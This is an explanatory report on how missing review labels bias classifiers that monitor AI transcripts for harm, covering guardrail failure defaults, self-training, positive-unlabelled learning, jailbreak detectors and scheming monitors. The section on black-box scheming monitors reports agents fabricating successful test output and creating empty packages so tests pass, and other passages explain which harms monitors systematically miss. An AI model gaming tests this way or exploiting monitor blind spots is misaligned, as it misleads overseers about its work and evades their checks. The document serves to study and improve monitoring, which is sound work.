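Since c(x) can't exceed 1, a score is also never higher than the true probability, apart from the classifier's own errors in fitting the data. Bekker and Davis mention a method that uses this to identify reliable harmful cases, because anything more likely than not to be labelled harmful is also more likely than not to be harmful. So an operator can trust a high score, but a low score may mean either that the transcript is harmless or that reviewers seldom confirm that kind of harm.

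The review process in the running example is an extreme case of a varying c, where c(x) is 1 above the old monitor's threshold and 0 below it, and 0.4 is the average. If the new classifier receives all the inputs the old monitor had and fits the recorded labels perfectly, it will score every transcript below the old threshold at exactly 0, including the harmful ones. Elkind similarly warns that when benign labels come from rules of thumb, in the worst case the model learns only to reproduce the rules, and attackers can use whatever the rules let through.

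Real classifiers don't fit their training labels exactly. If a missed transcript is very similar to several confirmed ones, the classifier will probably give them all similar scores, between 0 and 1. That helps with missed phishing more than with harm unlike anything in the confirmed set.

### Defaults inside the software

An operator can end up with default-benign labels without choosing them. Language models now do much of the first-pass review, as when Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. Sometimes a check crashes, the model refuses to answer, or the software can't interpret the model's output. The software still has to return a value. If the field allows only "flagged" or "not flagged", the software can't record the result as "unknown" and may record it as "not flagged" instead.

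OpenAI's Guardrails library runs safety checks on the messages going into and out of a model. By default, if a check fails to run, for example because the developer entered an invalid model name, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False` and the application carries on. A check that runs and finds nothing wrong returns the same value. The documentation calls this "fail-safe" mode. An optional "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead.

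Recording unchecked cases as benign by default is reasonable in a live product, which shouldn't stop working because of a typing error in its settings. But if someone later uses those records as training labels, one misspelt model name could add a week of unchecked transcripts to the training data as benign examples.

Mend's *Error handling* page describes the same default in another guardrails library. A network error or a missing software component produces `enforcement_triggered=False`. The stated reason is that an execution error is not a safety violation. But this library also returns `execution_failed=True`, so an operator can remove the failed checks from a training set if the log includes both fields.

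Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives developers one interface to many safety classifiers, with different rules for different classifiers. One of these is Llama Guard, a language model that labels content as safe or unsafe. According to the *Llama Guard* page, the library marks content as valid unless the model's output contains the word "unsafe". By that rule, an empty answer, a string of nonsense or a refusal to read the material would count as valid, but a refusal containing the word "unsafe" would count as a violation. The library keeps the raw output, so an operator who suspects a problem can look for answers that were not verdicts.

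The library has the opposite default for another classifier. According to its *WildGuard* page, if the software can't find the model's verdict on a request, or on a response the model was supposed to judge, it marks the content as invalid and adds a `parse_failure` marker. The stated reason is that a response should never pass silently as safe.

Treating a failed check as harmful is safer when deciding what to block, but it can ruin a set of labels, where the only accurate entry for a failed check is "not judged". If a million transcripts included 1,000 harmful ones and the grading model failed on 1% of them all at random, an operator who ignored the failure marker would record about 10,000 benign transcripts as harmful. Recording the failures as benign would hide only about 10 harmful transcripts. But failures may not be random. If the grading model tended to refuse dangerous material and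 did so for a third of the harmful transcripts, recording failures as benign would hide about 333 of them.

### Experiments on malware and malicious domains

DeLoach and colleagues tested the default on nearly a million Android apps from Google's app store and about 59,000 from two malware collections. They counted an app as malware if at least 10 of 54 antivirus programs flagged it and as benign if none did, and left out the rest. They then hid malware in the benign set, in amounts up to 3%, and trained three ordinary classifiers that treated the whole set as benign. A fourth, a modified logistic regression, treated the set as unlabelled. They gave it the share of malware in that set, and its training penalised predictions whose average departed from this share.

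The performance measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. This area depends only on the order in which a classifier ranks the apps. With very little hidden malware, ordinary logistic regression did slightly better than the modified version. As the amount of hidden malware grew, the ordinary classifiers got worse and the modified one improved.

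That improvement is odd, since hiding malware shouldn't make anything easier to learn. DeLoach and colleagues think it likely happened because the unlabelled set grew as they added apps to it. The comparison also favoured the modified method because the researchers raised the share they gave it whenever they hid more malware, and an operator wouldn't know the right figure. In a second experiment, they varied the number of confirmed malware samples. The modified method had its biggest advantage when there were few samples and almost no advantage when there were many.

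If the hidden malware was similar to the rest, c was about constant, and an ideal classifier with unlimited data would have kept the same ranking. The ordinary classifiers had a finite number of examples, and the hidden cases blurred the difference between the two groups, which may explain their decline. The form of the model also matters. Elkan and Noto point out that logistic regression may not be able to match both the true probabilities and the probabilities of having a label exactly. For instance, if the true probabilities follow its S-shaped curve up to 1, the probabilities of having a label level off at c, which an ordinary logistic curve can't do.

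A second set of experiments comes from Elkind, chief data scientist at DNSFilter, which sells protection against malicious domains. Elkind therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but the data are public and not all the results favour the alternative. The first experiment used 832,271 domain names that malware had generated to contact its operators, and 603,387 popular legitimate ones. The generated names often look like random typing, so they are fairly easy to recognise.

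Elkind moved between 5% and 55% of the malicious names into the benign set, in steps of five percentage points, and trained the same neural network in two ways. One version treated the whole mixed set as benign. The other used a published method called (TED)ⁿ, which estimates how much of the mixed set is malicious, removes that share of the most suspicious names, trains on the rest as benign, and repeats. Four measures compared their predictions on correctly labelled test data:

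- the error rate
- the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth
- cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes very heavily
- cross-entropy without the most extreme 5% of cases

On domain names, (TED)ⁿ beat the default by a statistically significant margin in 43 of the 44 comparisons. The exception was the comparison with ordinary cross-entropy when only 5% of the malicious names were hidden.

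Results were mixed on malware, which was tested with EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 300,000 malicious and 300,000 benign training samples. With 5% of the malware hidden, (TED)ⁿ had no significant advantage on any measure and did worse than the default on the Brier score. Its Brier score was significantly better only once 20% of the malware was hidden, and its error rate was consistently better only from 40%. On ordinary cross-entropy it was worse at every level, because it got a small number of programs very badly wrong. Elkind attributes the weaker results partly to malware being harder to recognise, which causes the method to remove some unusual benign programs along with the hidden malware.

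EMBER also has 300,000 unlabelled programs, and in a third experiment Elkind added these to the benign ones. This is closer to the situation an operator faces, because nobody had chosen which malware to hide. (TED)ⁿ again had the better Brier score and the worse cross-entropy. Its error rate was also lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The significance tests in all three experiments are rough, because they rely on five training runs with overlapping data.

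All four of these measures depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. A classifier that ranked every program perfectly but gave each one 0.45 times the correct score would do badly on all four, and the operator could correct it by lowering the threshold. The error rates fit this explanation. In both of the first two experiments, the test statistic for the error rate jumped when the hidden share went from 50% to 55%, from 5.5 to 142 for malware. If the error rate used the usual threshold of 0.5, the formula predicts a jump there, because c drops below 0.5 and an ideal classifier trained on the default would flag nothing. Elkind did not test the default with a corrected threshold, so the results may overstate what an operator would gain by abandoning the default.

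In another respect, the experiments understate the harm of recording unlabelled cases as benign. Elkind hid a random portion of the malicious cases, so all kinds had roughly the same chance of keeping their labels. The formula predicts the worst damage when one kind of attack is much harder to confirm than another, and neither study tested that condition.

### When the default is a reasonable choice

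Recording unlabelled transcripts as benign has one clear advantage over dropping them, which is that the ordinary benign ones stay in the training data and the classifier is less likely to flag them. As in the previous section, training only on reviewed cases could make the predicted amount of unflagged harm about 130 times too high. A classifier that matches the default-benign record will have a much smaller error. It will predict 400 harmful transcripts in the whole million when there are actually 1,000, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

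If very little harm is hidden, recording unlabelled cases as benign makes the classifier hardly any worse. When c(x) is at least 0.9 everywhere, a threshold of 0.5 misses only some of the transcripts whose true probability of harm is between 50% and 56%. More complicated methods may do worse here, as they did on some measures in both malware studies, because they discard correct benign labels or learn less from them.

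"Very little" has to mean little compared with the confirmed harm, though, not with all traffic. In the running example, only 0.06% of the transcripts that the default records as benign are harmful, while the lowest share in Elkind's first two experiments was about 4%. But the formula depends on c, and by that measure the example is worse than any of those experiments, because 60% of its harm is hidden, compared with at most 55% in theirs. When harm is rare, the share of wrong labels in the benign set is always tiny, so it is almost useless for judging how much harm is missing.

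Recording unlabelled cases as benign can also work when much of the harm is hidden, if the operator needs only a ranking and c is nearly constant. The operator in the example sends reviewers the 5,000 highest-scoring transcripts, so multiplying every score by 0.4 would not change which ones are sent. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* confirms that training labelled cases against unlabelled ones gives an optimal classifier under mild conditions. It also shows that this approach gives biased estimates of performance, so test data filled in the same way will give misleading results.

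Random review would make c the same for every harmful transcript, but it would find only about five, too few to train on. Reviewing the transcripts the old monitor flagged finds far more, but c(x) then depends heavily on what that monitor could already detect.

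## Filling the gaps with predicted labels

An operator can predict labels for the 995,000 unlabelled transcripts and train on the predictions, instead of dropping those transcripts or recording them all as benign. A predicted label used for training is called a *pseudo-label*. It can come from the classifier itself or from an outside source, such as a language model, a list of keywords, or the instruction that produced a synthetic example.

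### Self-training

When a classifier learns from its own predictions, the procedure is called *self-training*:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled transcripts.
2. Use it to score the unlabelled ones.
3. Keep the most confident predictions and treat them as labels.
4. Retrain on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together, then go back to step 2.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain that step 3 is meant to avoid training on labels that may be wrong. When harm is rare, though, this step keeps almost only benign predictions.

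The unlabelled pool in the running example holds 600 harmful transcripts and 994,400 benign ones, so the odds against a given transcript being harmful are about 1,657 to 1. Suppose the classifier is well calibrated and the operator keeps predictions with at least 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) as pseudo-labels for training. By Bayes' rule, a transcript gets a harmful pseudo-label only if its content favours harm by at least about 31,500 to 1 (19 × 1,657). A transcript with no evidence either way gets a benign pseudo-label, and so does one whose content favours harm by 87 to 1, because it is still 95% likely to be benign (1,657 / 19 ≈ 87).

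The first classifier won't be calibrated for this pool, because its training set was 8% harmful. It starts from odds of 11.5 to 1 against harm, so evidence of about 220 to 1 is enough for a harmful pseudo-label, and many of those labels will be wrong. Suppose it confidently labels 200 transcripts harmful, half of them correctly, and 900,000 benign, 300 of them wrongly. The next training set then has 600 harmful labels and 904,600 benign ones. The harmful share has dropped from 8% to 0.07%, so the second classifier starts from odds of about 1,500 to 1 against harm. Few new transcripts can now reach a 95% probability of harm, so the second round adds almost only benign labels. The 300 harmful transcripts labelled benign also lower the scores of similar transcripts, as default-benign labels do.

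Results from computer security suggest that the gains may be modest. Apruzzese and colleagues compared nine methods that combine a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one, on nine public datasets of cyberattacks. In some cases the unlabelled data brought a small but statistically significant improvement. None of the earlier studies they reviewed had properly isolated what the unlabelled data contributed.

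### Adjustments for rare harm

One remedy is a separate threshold for each class. The operator might accept a harmful pseudo-label at 60% confidence but a benign one only if the chance of harm is below 0.01%. This produces more harmful labels, but up to 40% of those near the threshold will be wrong. The benign labels will nearly all be correct, but almost all will be for easy transcripts, such as requests for recipes. So the classifier still has to learn about suspicious but harmless transcripts from the 4,600 that reviewers cleared.

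An operator who knows the base rate can also make the pseudo-labels match it. If 0.1% of a million transcripts are harmful and reviewers have confirmed 400, another 600 must be in the unlabelled pool, so the operator labels the 600 highest-scoring ones harmful and the rest benign. If half of those 600 labels are right, the number of harmful transcripts labelled benign falls from 600 to 300, but 300 benign transcripts are now labelled harmful, and they make up 30% of all the harmful labels. The (TED)ⁿ method that Elkind tested relies on a similar estimate. The base rate is hard to estimate because random review finds so few harmful transcripts.

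With *soft labels*, the training set records the classifier's estimated probability that a transcript is harmful instead of a 0 or a 1. Suppose 10,000 transcripts each have a 6% chance of being harmful. Rounding each one to its more likely label would record none as harmful, although about 600 are. Soft labels record 0.06 for each, which adds up to 600. But a classifier that trains on its own soft labels needs additional information to improve, because the usual training loss for a transcript labeled 0.06 is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.06, which it already does.

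None of these methods records how unsure the operator should be about the filled-in labels. Rubin, whose classes of missing data appeared in the first section, developed *multiple imputation* for this purpose. The analyst draws a 0 or a 1 at random for every unlabelled transcript, according to its estimated probability, and does this several times to make several complete datasets. Before each draw, the analyst also varies the model that supplies the probabilities, within the range that the real labels allow. The analyst then runs the same calculation on each dataset, averages the results, and works out the variance of that average:

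T = Ū + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here m is the number of datasets, Ū is the average of the variances that the analyst would report for each dataset alone, and B is the variance between the m results. Suppose five completed datasets contain 720, 1,310, 890, 1,150 and 930 harmful transcripts. The average is 1,000 and B is 53,500. Each dataset covers the whole million, so it has no sampling error and Ū is zero. T is then 1.2 × 53,500 = 64,200, which gives a standard error of about 253. An analyst who filled in only one dataset would get one of the five totals and couldn't tell from it that the total could be off by hundreds.

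To apply this to a monitor, the operator would train five classifiers, one on each dataset, and average their scores. This takes five times as much training. Where the five classifiers disagree, the score depends heavily on predicted labels, so human review would be more useful there than elsewhere. The five datasets share the assumptions of the model that filled them in. If that model extrapolates badly below the old monitor's threshold, where there are no real labels, all five datasets will be wrong in the same direction and the standard error will be too small.

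### Using the chance of review

Chang and Wiens add outside information to soft labels by modelling who gets tested. They study medical records that count untested patients as healthy. Frequently tested groups therefore have more recorded illness, so a classifier trained on these records can mistake frequent testing for high risk.

Their method uses expectation-maximization, a general technique that alternates between guessing the missing values and refitting the model to the guesses. It begins with two models. One, trained on tested patients, estimates the chance of illness, and the other estimates the chance that a patient gets a test. Every tested patient keeps the real label, and every untested patient gets the first model's current estimate as a soft label. The first model then trains on everyone, with this loss for each patient:

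L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

L is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Q is the real label or the soft label, ŷ is the new estimate, t̂ is the chance of a test, and ỹ is the recorded label, which is 0 for everyone untested. The method then updates the soft labels and repeats the steps until the estimates settle.

The first part of the loss is the ordinary loss for training on soft labels. The second part lowers the estimate for an untested patient, and lowers it more if similar patients usually get tested. For example, if an untested patient's soft label is 0.30, the loss is lowest at an estimate of about 0.29 when the chance of a test is 10%, and about 0.24 when it is 80%. The real labels of tested patients stay fixed, which anchors the estimates.

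Chang and Wiens first tried this on simulated patients, of whom a quarter were ill and a quarter were tested. They varied the true relationship between the patients' data and the illness. Their method had a median AUC of 0.787, while counting untested patients as healthy gave 0.657. Training on tested patients alone had a higher median, 0.815, but was much less reliable, with a worst result of 0.623 compared with 0.768 for their method.

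The researchers also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors had tested about 90% of these patients, so the researchers treated the recorded labels as ground truth and hid some of them to simulate testing policies. In the setting they highlight, the method had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative. A model trained on all the labels scored 0.633, only 0.013 higher than the method.

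The method cannot help with the running example as it stands. When a case has no chance of being tested, the second part of the loss no longer depends on the estimate, and Chang and Wiens say that the method cannot learn about such cases. All 995,000 transcripts below the old monitor's threshold had no chance of being reviewed, so they would keep roughly the scores that a classifier trained on reviewed transcripts gives them, with all the problems described earlier. An operator would have to review some of them at random before the method could help.

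### Ten months of self-labelled jailbreaks

Self-training can work very well under favourable conditions. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, and new ones keep appearing, so a fixed detector slowly becomes outdated. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a small language model as a detector on the first month's prompts, using labels they supplied. Each week after that, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on everything so far, treating its labels as correct. Unlike the standard procedure above, this keeps every prediction, including the doubtful ones.

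At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the self-trained detector had a recall of 99.7%, the same as a detector retrained each week on true labels. A detector that was never retrained had a recall of 95.8%. Piet and colleagues attribute the self-trained detector's success to jailbreaks changing slowly, which gave it time to learn each variation while it still resembled earlier ones.

Self-training sometimes did worse than no retraining. When the researchers supplied labels for only one week, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a 1% rate, its recall was 97.5%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. Keeping only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain also gave slightly lower recall than no retraining, at 97.8%. In another test, the researchers retrained only the last layer of the model. Self-training then reduced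 recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while retraining with true labels raised it to 99.9%.

The detector also failed on attacks that didn't resemble its training data. Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods that attach strange-looking strings of text to harmful requests. Of the prompts that produced harmful output, the self-trained detector caught 10% of those from one method and 14% of those from the other. Self-training can't fix this, because the detector would label the attacks it missed as benign and then train on those labels.

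The data were also easier for self-training than live traffic would be. About 17% of the prompts were jailbreaks, so if the detector labelled prompts at the threshold that gave 99.7% recall and 0.1% false positives, about 99.5% of its harmful pseudo-labels would be right. In the running example, the same detector would label 997 harmful transcripts and 999 benign ones as harmful, so only half of its harmful pseudo-labels would be right. The researchers also drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 exploits, according to their popularity at the time, so the same exploits recurred with different harmful requests.

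Some of the benign labels were filled in by default. To look for jailbreaks among prompts from ordinary users, the researchers ran each prompt through a language model and read the roughly 1,200 that led to toxic output. They found 54 jailbreaks and labeled all the other prompts benign, including those they hadn't read. Any jailbreak that failed to produce toxic output from this model would probably have been labeled benign too.

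### Labels from keywords and language models

A labeller outside the classifier can supply information that the classifier lacks, and a list of keywords is the kind that takes the least work to make. Piet and colleagues used one while cleaning a collection of prompts from online forums. They searched for phrases that often appear in reusable jailbreaks, such as "if you have understood", and found 318 prompts. They read them all and confirmed 223, then read the other 1,320 candidates and found 715 more. If they had used the search results as labels, precision would have been 70% and recall 24%.

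The search also missed every jailbreak that already contained a harmful request. There were 72 of these among the 715 prompts it missed, while all 223 confirmed prompts were templates with a space for the user to insert a request. The search found about a quarter of such templates. A classifier trained on the search results would have learned that jailbreaks already containing a harmful request are benign.

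Language models can recognise harm in many more forms than a keyword search can, but their mistakes also cluster. A model reads every transcript in much the same way, so if it misses one agent that copies customer records slowly, because each step looks routine, it will probably miss the next one. In the terms of the previous section, its confirmation probability is high for some kinds of harm and very low for others.

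Having several models label each transcript helps less than it seems to, because the models can share a bias. Suppose three models each miss 30% of harmful transcripts. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 2.7%. If the same transcripts are difficult for all three, they could all miss the same 30%. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found a shared bias in false alarms. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 51% of those that addressed the reader four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. All seven language models in the study showed this bias, so a majority vote among them would not have removed it. However, Haiku did not show the bias in conversations with chatbots, and the study concerns false alarms, so it is only indirect evidence about missed harm.

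A labeller that works differently should miss different cases. Piet and colleagues built one that tests a jailbreak's effect instead of how the prompt looks. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a language model answers them. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated attacks, of which the self-trained detector had caught 10% and 14%. It also caught 75% of the successful jailbreaks in the main dataset that the self-trained detector had missed. That is less than the 95.9% of successful jailbreaks it caught overall, so even these two very different methods missed some of the same jailbreaks.

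### When the missed cases differ from the rest

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured how much it matters which cases a language model misses. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate the pay premium for remote jobs.

The labels did well on the usual check, since nearly every posting the model labeled remote was in fact remote. But the model missed 55% of the remote postings, and these paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. It reliably found postings that mentioned remote work near the top, but missed those that mentioned it in the middle or at the end of a long description, and long descriptions tend to advertise better-paid jobs. With the model's labels, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than others. Correcting the estimate with a sample of postings that readers had checked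 raised it to about 15%.

Farahat then kept the number of misses the same in each group of similar postings but chose the missed postings at random. This removed two thirds of the bias, so the remaining third came from the number of misses. Removing all the misses removed all the bias, while removing the false alarms made no difference. A developer who checked only the flagged postings would have found the false alarms but not the misses that caused the bias.

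Farahat was estimating a pay gap, not training a classifier, so the two-thirds figure won't apply to monitors, but the same mechanism can make them less accurate. Suppose a language model labels the 1,000 harmful transcripts in the running example, again half phishing and half login misuse, and misses 55%. If it misses them at random, it finds 225 of each kind. The confirmation probability is then constant, so a classifier trained on these labels still ranks transcripts correctly. If the model instead finds 430 phishing cases and 20 login misuse cases, its recall is still 45%, but the confirmation probability is 86% for phishing and 4% for login misuse, and the classifier no longer ranks transcripts correctly. Checking the flagged transcripts could give the same precision for both sets of labels.

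### Labels that come from the instruction

Developers who have too few harmful examples can ask a language model to write some and take the label from the request. If they asked for a phishing attempt, they label the output harmful. The label is wrong whenever the model doesn't do what they asked. If it refuses 100 of 1,000 requests and nobody removes the refusals, the training set will contain 100 apologies labeled as harmful. Refusals also resemble one another, so the classifier can easily learn to treat an apology as a sign of harm.

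Markov and colleagues had noisy labels of this kind in OpenAI's 2022 moderation experiments. They added synthetic examples whose labels came from the prompts that generated them, and the classifier performed worse. Language models have since become much better at following instructions, so this result is weak evidence about synthetic data from current models.

By 2025 Anthropic was training its Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks, on synthetic data that language models generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Human testers then spent thousands of hours trying to get past the classifiers. Their success shows that synthetic data can support a useful classifier, but not how many of the labels were right. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI measured the effect of adding one noisy set of examples, while Anthropic tested a finished system.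 Piet and colleagues say the approach doesn't deal with changes in jailbreaks over time.

Developers have since applied the idea to agents. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for *scheming*, in which an agent secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The monitors are language models that follow written instructions and have access only to the agent's inputs and outputs. The team chose the instructions by how well they worked on 2,000 synthetic records of agents at work, then tested the monitors on 7,500 more realistic records. They report that improvements on the synthetic data carried over to the realistic data. But the gains soon levelled off, and picking the best of 15 candidate instructions worked as well as much more elaborate refinement.

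Wrong labels probably do less damage when developers use them only to choose among instructions. A classifier trained on 100 mislabelled refusals can learn the mistake directly, but when developers are choosing among 15 fixed instructions, the same errors matter only if they change which one scores highest.

### Whether to correct default labels

Developers also take labels from instructions when they test a monitor, and they disagree about what to do when the agent didn't follow its instructions. This came up in the comments on *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, a 2025 progress report by James, Rich and Simon, who appear to have co-written the study just described. They ran agents in an attack mode, with instructions to carry out some sabotage in secret, and in an honest mode, without those instructions. Each record got a default label from the mode, "scheming" or "non-scheming". "Default"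 here refers to the agent's instructions, not to an assumption that unlabelled cases are benign.

The default labels were wrong in both directions. Some agents in attack mode refused or submitted an empty answer, and some in honest mode cheated without being told to. One agent invented the output of a successful test run when the real tests had failed, and others created empty software packages so that their tests would pass. The developers counted this cheating as scheming, which they defined loosely to include deliberately gaming the measure of success.

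To correct the labels, the team had language models search the records for specific kinds of misconduct. People made the final decision on honest-mode records that looked suspicious and on attack-mode records where the models found no attempted sabotage. The team acknowledges that these models probably make some of the same mistakes as the monitors being tested. Relabeling would then correct the errors that language models can easily detect and leave the harder ones, which would make the monitors look better than they are. The team relabeled anyway because it cared more about building a good monitor than about having an unbiased score.

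A reader asked why the original labels would be any fairer, and one of the developers agreed that they wouldn't be. He thought default labels make a monitor look worse than it is under most reasonable assumptions, while relabelling with a language model's help raises the measured performance and eventually makes it too high. He said the report had stressed the overestimate because developers have to show that their results aren't inflated.

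A footnote in the report gives figures for checking this. Suppose 4% of the default labels are wrong, and the monitor classifies 60% of those records correctly. Out of 1,000 records, 40 have wrong labels, and the monitor gets 24 of them right and 16 wrong. Suppose it also gets 900 of the other 960 right. Its true score is then 924 out of 1,000.

| Labels used to score the monitor | Verdicts counted as right | Measured accuracy |
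|---|---|---|
| Default labels | 916 | 91.6% |
| 8 wrong labels corrected, all cases the monitor gets right | 924 | 92.4% |
| 24 wrong labels corrected, all cases the monitor gets right | 940 | 94.0% |
| All 40 wrong labels corrected | 924 | 92.4% |

With the default labels, the monitor's score is 0.8 points too low, because it loses credit for the 24 cases where it is right and the label is wrong but gains credit for the 16 where both are wrong. Each correction of a label that the monitor disagreed with adds 0.1 points, so eight corrections bring the score to its true value and any more inflate it. If the relabelling model makes exactly the same mistakes as the monitor, it corrects all 24 of the first group and none of the 16, and the score ends up 1.6 points too high. This is twice the upper limit on inflation given in the footnote, 0.8 points, which in this example is the amount by which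 the default labels understate accuracy.

The developer's claim about default labels holds only if the monitor is right about more than half of the mislabelled cases. If it were right about 10 of the 40, its true score would be 910, but the default labels would give it 930. This could happen if agents in honest mode often cheated too subtly for the monitor to detect. The monitor would classify these cases as "non-scheming", matching their default labels, so each miss would count as a success.

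An example from Farahat's study supports the developer. Employers on LinkedIn can mark a job as remote in a separate field, and the language model sometimes labeled a posting remote when the employer had not marked it that way. In 86% of those cases, the text of the posting showed that the model was right, so treating the field as ground truth would have understated the model's precision.

Another reader of the scheming report objected that the procedure might be circular, because subtle misconduct could be hard for any language model to detect, whatever its instructions. The developers replied that the labelling models had advantages over the monitors, such as knowing which sabotage task an agent had received. The team had also found that a set of narrow instructions caught more misconduct than one general instruction. But they accepted that closer human review might be the only way to be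 certain of avoiding an error that all language models share.

The developers treated their test data differently from their training data. When review showed that a default label in the test data was wrong, they left the record out instead of relabelling it, and they acknowledge that this may introduce a bias. Leaving these records out probably made the test easier, because agents that cheat without instructions are a likely source of wrong labels and are also hard for a monitor to classify. The final monitor had an AUC of 0.939 on the test data, compared with 0.935 for the team's first instruction, before any optimisation. Errors in a few labels could account for a difference that small. The footnote suggests labelling a random sample of records by hand, which would let the team estimate how many labels are wrong and how often the monitor is right about them.

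## Learning from confirmed cases and unlabelled traffic

Self-training, soft labels and multiple imputation all assign guessed labels to unlabelled transcripts. *Positive-unlabelled learning* instead trains a classifier on the confirmed harmful cases and an unlabelled pool of both harmful and harmless traffic. It relies on an assumption about how reviewers found the confirmed cases.

The basic assumption is that the confirmed cases are a random draw from all harmful cases, so the confirmation probability c(x) is the same number, c, for every harmful transcript. Elkan and Noto call this "selected completely at random" and compare it to Rubin's "missing completely at random", but the comparison holds only among harmful transcripts. Nobody confirms a benign transcript as harmful, so in traffic as a whole, whether a transcript has a label depends on whether it is harmful, and Rubin's scheme would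 class the labels as missing not at random. Learning is still possible because the assumption fixes the form of that dependence, with the chance of a label being c for harmful transcripts and zero for benign ones.

Flag-then-review breaks the assumption, because it confirms only harm that the old monitor could detect. For now, this section assumes that the 400 confirmed cases in the running example are a random 40% of the 1,000 harmful transcripts. The next section covers methods for non-random confirmation.

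### Elkan and Noto's method

The method has four steps:

1. Set aside a random fifth of all transcripts, confirmed and unconfirmed alike.
2. On the rest, train a classifier to tell confirmed cases from everything else.
3. Average its scores on the confirmed cases in the part set aside. The average is the estimate of c.
4. Divide every score by that estimate.

Step 2 is the same as training on default-benign labels. As shown earlier, the resulting score is c × P(harmful | x), so a transcript that is certain to be harmful should score c. The average score of known harmful cases can therefore be used to estimate c.

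In the example, the part set aside contains about 80 confirmed cases. If their scores average 0.4, dividing by 0.4 turns a score of 0.36 into a probability of 0.9, and a score of 0.02 into 0.05. The operator can also estimate the total number of harmful transcripts as 400 / 0.4 = 1,000, without reading any more transcripts.

Elkan and Noto also give a version that reweights the training data. Each unlabelled transcript goes into the training set twice, once as harmful with weight w and once as benign with weight 1 − w, where g is its score from step 2:

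w = ((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g))

For a score of 0.36 and c = 0.4, w is 0.84. This matches the earlier example, in which 540 of the 640 similar unlabelled transcripts were harmful. The weights work like soft labels, but they account for the harmful cases that reviewers have already removed from the pool.

Elkan and Noto tested both versions on protein records, using 2,453 from a specialised database and 4,906 from a general one. They had earlier found that 348 of the general records also belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained on all the true labels had an F1 score of 0.947, compared with 0.942 for reweighting and 0.931 for dividing by c. The best earlier method scored 0.928 and needed about 300 times as much training as reweighting. The test was much easier than monitoring, since 88% of the positive records already had labels and 38% of all the records were positive.

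Step 3 assumes that the content of every confirmed case makes harm certain. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) call this assumption unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. Many confirmed cases will look like harmless ones. If transcripts resembling the confirmed cases are on average only 50% likely to be harmful, the scores in step 3 average 0.2 instead of 0.4. The operator then expects 2,000 harmful transcripts instead of 1,000, and a score of 0.36 becomes a probability of 1.8, which is impossible.

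Uneven confirmation causes an error in the other direction. Suppose there are 500 cases of phishing and 500 of slow copying of records, all unmistakable, and reviewers confirm 80% of the phishing cases and 5% of the copying cases, as in the earlier example. They confirm 400 + 25 = 425 cases, whose scores average about 0.76 because nearly all of them are phishing. The operator concludes that there are about 562 harmful transcripts, 137 of them unconfirmed, when 575 are actually unconfirmed. The estimate of c comes only from cases that reviewers found, so it over-represents the kinds of harm they find easily.

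### Computing the training loss without benign labels

Another approach changes what the classifier minimises in training. A classifier learns by reducing its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Write loss(f,+) for the loss of classifier f on a transcript if the correct label is harmful, and loss(f,−) if it is benign. With complete labels, the average loss over all traffic, or *risk*, would be:

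R(f) = π E_P[loss(f,+)] + (1 − π) E_N[loss(f,−)]

Here π is the base rate, E_P is the average over harmful transcripts and E_N is the average over benign ones. Under random confirmation, the confirmed cases P can stand in for all harmful transcripts. The operator has no random sample of benign transcripts, but does have unlabelled traffic, U, which is a mixture of the two classes. Counting all of U as benign gives an average loss of:

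E_U[loss(f,−)] = π E_P[loss(f,−)] + (1 − π) E_N[loss(f,−)]

Solving this for the benign part and substituting it into the risk gives:

R(f) = π E_P[loss(f,+)] + E_U[loss(f,−)] − π E_P[loss(f,−)]

The operator can estimate every term if π is known. The traffic term, E_U[loss(f,−)], treats all traffic as benign, so it wrongly penalises the classifier for giving high scores to the harmful transcripts hidden there. The subtracted term removes that penalty without anyone having to identify those transcripts, because their average loss should equal that of the confirmed cases. Kiryo and colleagues trace this estimate to earlier work by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that for a fixed classifier it is right on average over repeated samples.

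The old monitor can be used to check the formula, with each wrong decision counting as a loss of 1. Per million transcripts, the monitor flags 5,000, of which 400 are harmful, and misses another 600 harmful ones. The formula gives 600 + 5,000 − 400 = 5,200 errors, which matches the correct total of 600 misses and 4,600 false alarms. But this requires the monitor to catch 40% of the confirmed cases, the same share as it catches of all harmful transcripts. If the confirmed cases all came from the monitor's own flags, it would appear to catch all 1,000 harmful transcripts, and the formula would give 0 + 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 errors.

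With random confirmation, unlabelled traffic is a good substitute for benign labels. Kiryo and colleagues cite a theoretical comparison of the two, in which n_P, n_U and n_N are the numbers of confirmed, unlabelled and randomly chosen benign examples. For models that aren't too flexible, unlabelled data gives a tighter limit on the classifier's error when:

π / √n_P + 1 / √n_U < (1 − π) / √n_N

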